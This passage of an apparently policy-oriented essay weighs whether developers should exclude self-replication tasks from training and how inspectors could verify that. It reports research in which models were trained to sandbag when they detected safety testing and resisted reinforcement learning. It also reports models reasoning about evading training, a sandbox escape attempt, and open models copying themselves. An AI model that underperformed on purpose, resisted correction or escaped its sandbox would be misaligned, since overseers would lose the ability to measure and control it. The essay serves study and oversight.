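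In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether this can work by training versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform. One version wrote faulty code when it saw a sign that a safety team was testing it. It passed about 65 percent of the coding tests without that sign and about 20 percent with it. The researchers then rewarded it for correct code, but its score with the sign present hardly changed. In a separate experiment on writing fast code for graphics processors, another version kept underperforming for more than 500 training steps, while a model that had only been told to underperform recovered within 100.

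How much reinforcement learning restored performance depended heavily on how the model underperformed. On biology questions, a version that tried to pick any wrong answer rose from 25 percent accuracy to over 50 percent, because it sometimes picked the right answer by accident and training reinforced that. A version that always chose the shortest answer didn't improve at all.

If the arm without replication tasks scored poorly and then resisted reinforcement learning, a tester might conclude that exclusion had produced a lasting gap. But Jang's models would have shown much the same pattern, even though they had the skill all along. Imitation avoids this problem because it shows the model what to do instead of relying on the model to try it. It restored the hidden skills in 10 steps in the biology experiment and about 80 to 100 steps in the coding experiment. The coding examples came from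 a smaller model, so the tester may not need expert solutions.

Imitation doesn't fully show whether a model was hiding a skill, since a model that really lacks the skill might also learn it in 100 steps. Two other checks can help distinguish these cases. A second model, given only the code and a short explanation, could reliably tell Jang's models from weaker models that were doing their best. Adding a little random noise to the weights also raised the underperforming model's score for a while, but it only lowered the scores of models doing their best.

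These models were easy to detect partly because they reasoned openly about underperforming. Jang and colleagues also examined leading models that nobody had trained to underperform. Some reasoned explicitly about avoiding certain actions during training when they had enough information about their situation, and they did so more often when they had found that information themselves. The researchers did not test whether those models could resist real training in this way.

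## What exclusion would cost and how it could be checked

Nobody has yet measured how much exclusion would reduce a model's ability to replicate, so developers have to weigh fairly predictable drawbacks against an uncertain benefit. The drawbacks depend mostly on how broad the exclusion rule is.

### What a developer would give up

Models would lose very little useful skill if the rule excluded only tasks with a forbidden purpose. A rule that also excluded authorised work would remove practice at running servers and deploying models. That could make some systems less safe, since replacing leaked keys and updating old servers are also operations work.

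Screening takes computing power as well as labour. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began monitoring all tool-using reinforcement learning for its stronger models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead at roughly 20 percent of the computing power the monitored models use to produce their rollouts. A developer with no monitoring might face a similar overhead. But OpenAI's monitors already check for unauthorised access and data theft, so checking for weight copying and persistence too should add much less.

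A less obvious drawback is weaker safety testing. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for managing severe risks, commits it to estimating the full capability an adversary could get out of a model. This can include fine-tuning the model if OpenAI plans to release its weights. Even then, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound. If nobody could train on replication tasks, testers would have to rely on prompting and better harnesses, and would underestimate any model that needs a little training to do the tasks well or that is deliberately underperforming.

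The rule should therefore allow developers to train test copies, provided they never deploy them and later delete them. This exemption needs a separate check, because a test copy's successful rollouts would be excellent examples for training the next model by imitation.

### Benefits other than reduced ability

Exclusion gives staff and suppliers a clear norm. An engineer can recognise a task about evading removal much more easily than they can judge whether a model has become too capable. Anthropic already lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously, and a list of forbidden tasks would make it clearer what to report. Suppliers would have less reason to build such tasks if the large developers refused to buy them.

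Exclusion also prevents developers from deliberately training a model to specialise in replication. Ordinary training may produce a model that can replicate in easy conditions, but a few thousand dedicated tasks could make it much more reliable, particularly at steps that ordinary training rarely covers.

Finally, the records would be good evidence of intent. An order for 500 tasks about getting weights past access controls would show that somebody wanted the model to have that skill, which can't be inferred from the skill alone. If the developer had promised not to buy such tasks, the order would also be evidence that it broke its promise.

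A narrow rule provides nearly all of these benefits, so it seems worth adopting even if it hardly changes what the model can do.

### The risk of false assurance

The main objection to exclusion is that people will take it as proof that a model can't replicate. A model could still learn to do so, just as Opus 5 became good at exploiting software without deliberate training on cybersecurity tasks.

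Such a mistake could enter a developer's formal safety argument. OpenAI's framework allows a developer to argue that a model is safe because it can't carry out harmful tasks autonomously. Anthropic accepts in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that an early argument against sabotage by a model may rely heavily on the model's limited capabilities. A certificate of exclusion would be poor evidence for either argument, even though it would appear to support both.

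A similar dispute followed the Hugging Face attack. The forum post *We need a global training cutoff of April 2026* proposed that all developers exclude text written after that month from their training data, so that future models couldn't learn from accounts of the attack. One reply objected that reinforcement learning had caused the behaviour, so removing the accounts wouldn't help much. The response was that developers should at least avoid giving models specific examples of how to misbehave. The post also sensibly suggested settling the matter by training models with and without the material and comparing them.

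The objection is a strong reason not to cite exclusion in arguments about what a model can do. But it gives a developer little reason to keep the tasks in training, since the developer can exclude them and still run every test and apply every safeguard it would have used anyway.

### One developer or many

One developer's restraint does little about a risk that many developers create. Suppose ten developers have comparable models, and each has a probability q of losing control of a replicating model in a given year. If these events are independent,

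P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q₁₀)

The table uses an invented q of 2 percent and assumes that exclusion halves it, which is generous.

| Developers that exclude the tasks | Chance of at least one such event |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18.3% |
| 1 | 17.5% |
| 6 | 13.2% |
| 10 | 9.6% |

Anthropic uses similar reasoning in its policy. It separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace of development.

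A broad exclusion rule would make a developer's agents worse at work that customers want, so it probably needs an agreement among developers. This argument hardly applies to a narrow rule, because a developer that adopts one alone gives up little.

The first developer to exclude these tasks might also lead others to do so. In the July 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safety measure if there is strong evidence that the measure is a significant improvement and if it would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor. A narrow rule would easily meet the cost condition, but there is not yet strong evidence that it would be a significant improvement.

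### What an inspector could examine

An inspector has several kinds of record to work with, and each covers gaps in the others.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Environment inventory | Which tasks the developer declares, and where they came from | Tasks missing from the list |
| Task code | What the instruction asks for and what the grader rewards | How agents actually pass |
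| Supplier contracts | What the developer ordered, and sometimes why | Tasks the developer generated itself |
| Sampled rollouts | Listed actions within innocent tasks, including accidental practice | Rare actions, unless the sample is very large |
| Training logs | Which environments ran, how often, and what reward they gave | Runs the developer didn't disclose |

A random sample of tasks can miss rare cases, just as a sample of rollouts can. If an inspector reads n random tasks and finds none that the rule covers, the 95 percent upper limit on the covered share is about

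3 / n

If an inspector reads 3,000 tasks and finds none that are covered, the upper limit on the share of covered tasks is 0.1 percent, or 300 tasks in a collection of 300,000. The inspector should therefore also run a classifier over the whole collection and read every task it flags, along with some it doesn't.

The inspector also needs to know that the inventory is complete, and the training logs can help. Suppose the logs of a run the size of NVIDIA's main stage recorded 983,000 rollouts, but the environments on the inventory accounted for only 950,000. The other 33,000 must have come from environments not on the inventory, and would be enough for about 2,000 tasks at 16 attempts each. The inspector can also compare the number of tasks delivered under supplier contracts with the number listed.

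Environments also change during training, so the code an inspector reads may not be the code the model trained on. A developer could record a cryptographic fingerprint of each version in the training logs. The fingerprint is a short string that changes if anyone alters the files, so the inspector could check whether the files match the logged versions.

All these records come from the developer, who could hide a whole training run if determined to cheat. Comparing the logs with the data centre's own records of processor use would make hiding a run harder. Inspectors would also need to keep what they saw confidential, because environments are expensive trade secrets and any replication tasks among them could help someone else train a model.

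### Why a capability test can't replace the records

A capability test measures what a model can do, and many different training histories can lead to the same score. Bayes' rule gives the amount an inspector can learn from a score:

odds after the test = odds before × P(score | tasks used) / P(score | tasks excluded)

Suppose models trained on replication tasks succeed in 80 percent of attempts on average, and models that weren't succeed in 70 percent. Within each group, scores have a standard deviation of 20 points because the models differ in size and general training. A score of 80 percent is then only about 1.13 times as likely for a model trained on the tasks as for one that wasn't. An inspector who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the developer had used the tasks should raise that estimate to 53 percent.

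The model's transcripts may be more informative than its score. An unusual method that matches one supplier's tasks would suggest that the model had trained on them. Similarly, Opus 5's attempt to escape a sandbox resembled one that an earlier model had practised in training.

An inventory of training tasks can't put an upper limit on a model's ability to replicate. Two models can train on the same tasks and differ greatly at replication if one learned more in pretraining. An inventory also leaves out what a better harness, or later fine-tuning by somebody else, would add. Inspecting the records can establish whether a developer kept its promise to exclude replication-relevant tasks, but estimating how dangerous the model is requires testing it.

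### Replication in company policies

The two companies' safety policies give replication less weight than they once did. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, made autonomous replication a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic changed it to a "checkpoint" that would prompt further evaluation, because it had concluded that the levels of ability it first considered did not require the stricter standard. Version 3.0, from February 2026, has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage and automated research, but none for replication. In the July revision, the word "replication" appears only in the list of past changes.

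OpenAI classes autonomous replication as a Research Category, an area it studies but doesn't yet track closely. In April 2025 it said it didn't understand the threat well enough to do more. Air and colleagues point out that the ability to replicate autonomously therefore no longer delays a release by itself.

OpenAI's definition is also narrow. To meet it, a model has to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The model must do this without using abilities that OpenAI tracks under other categories, such as hacking. A model that spread by breaking into servers, as in the Palisade experiment, would fall mainly under cybersecurity.

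The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that replication should count as a top-level risk even when nobody can specify the harm that would follow. The objection is reasonable because a spreading model is hard to recall, whatever it does next. But the cybersecurity category has already triggered stronger safeguards for one model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra was the first to reach the framework's "Critical" level for hacking.

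Neither company's policy restricts which tasks a model may train on. OpenAI notes in its framework that reducing risk generally doesn't require reducing capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, relies on alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring.

Anthropic comes closest to keeping the records an inspector would want. It plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and to have AI search them for, among other things, training data or processes that conflict with its published constitution for Claude. It also commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Such a review would be a good way to check a promise to exclude certain tasks, but Anthropic has not made one.

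### Laws, statements and audits

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, lists models that copy themselves among possible systemic risks in recital 110. Recitals help people interpret a law but don't impose duties. Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how OpenAI applies the Code and California's law on frontier AI. The framework divides the relevant risk, loss of control, into three tiers. At the highest tier, a model might acquire resources and expand its capacity despite active countermeasures. That is close to replication, but OpenAI doesn't use the word in these tiers, and it calls most of them exploratory. The tiers also describe what a model can do, not how it was trained.

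Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) write in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that international statements on AI safety commonly list self-replication as a red line. Such a red line also concerns the outcome, so a developer could exclude every replication task and still cross it, or train on such tasks and not cross it because the model failed to learn.

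New audits are planned, but none clearly covers training environments. On 29 September 2026, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House is considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

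*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The dates for control standards are in January, so the auditors may be in place before anyone has settled what they should check. That would be a convenient time to add environment inventories and training logs to what they check.

Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to do so. If auditors mainly compare a developer's conduct with its own safety framework, they will examine training tasks only where the framework includes a commitment about them. A developer could make the exclusion of replication-relevant tasks part of the audit by committing to it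 in its framework.

### Developers who don't join

The accord's six signatories don't include Alibaba or Z.ai, whose open-weight models have already replicated themselves in experiments. Even much older open models can copy themselves when someone gives them access to the target machine. In early 2025, Pan and colleagues tested 32 systems under those conditions, and 11 succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The smallest of the 11 had about 14 billion weights. Nobody can recall those models, and their owners can train them on whatever they like.

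A signatory's model could also learn replication skills by training on recorded attempts by a non-signatory's model, so the rule should cover imitation data from every source.

Suppliers could slightly extend the reach of an agreement, because a supplier that refused to build replication tasks would also withhold them from buyers who had not signed it. But a developer that wanted the tasks could have a model generate them.

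It would still help if developers of open-weight models adopted a narrow rule, because anyone who wanted a specialised replicator would have to do the extra training themselves. If developers refuse, the places where a copy of their model might run have to be secured instead. Patched servers and strict identity checks at cloud providers work against any model.
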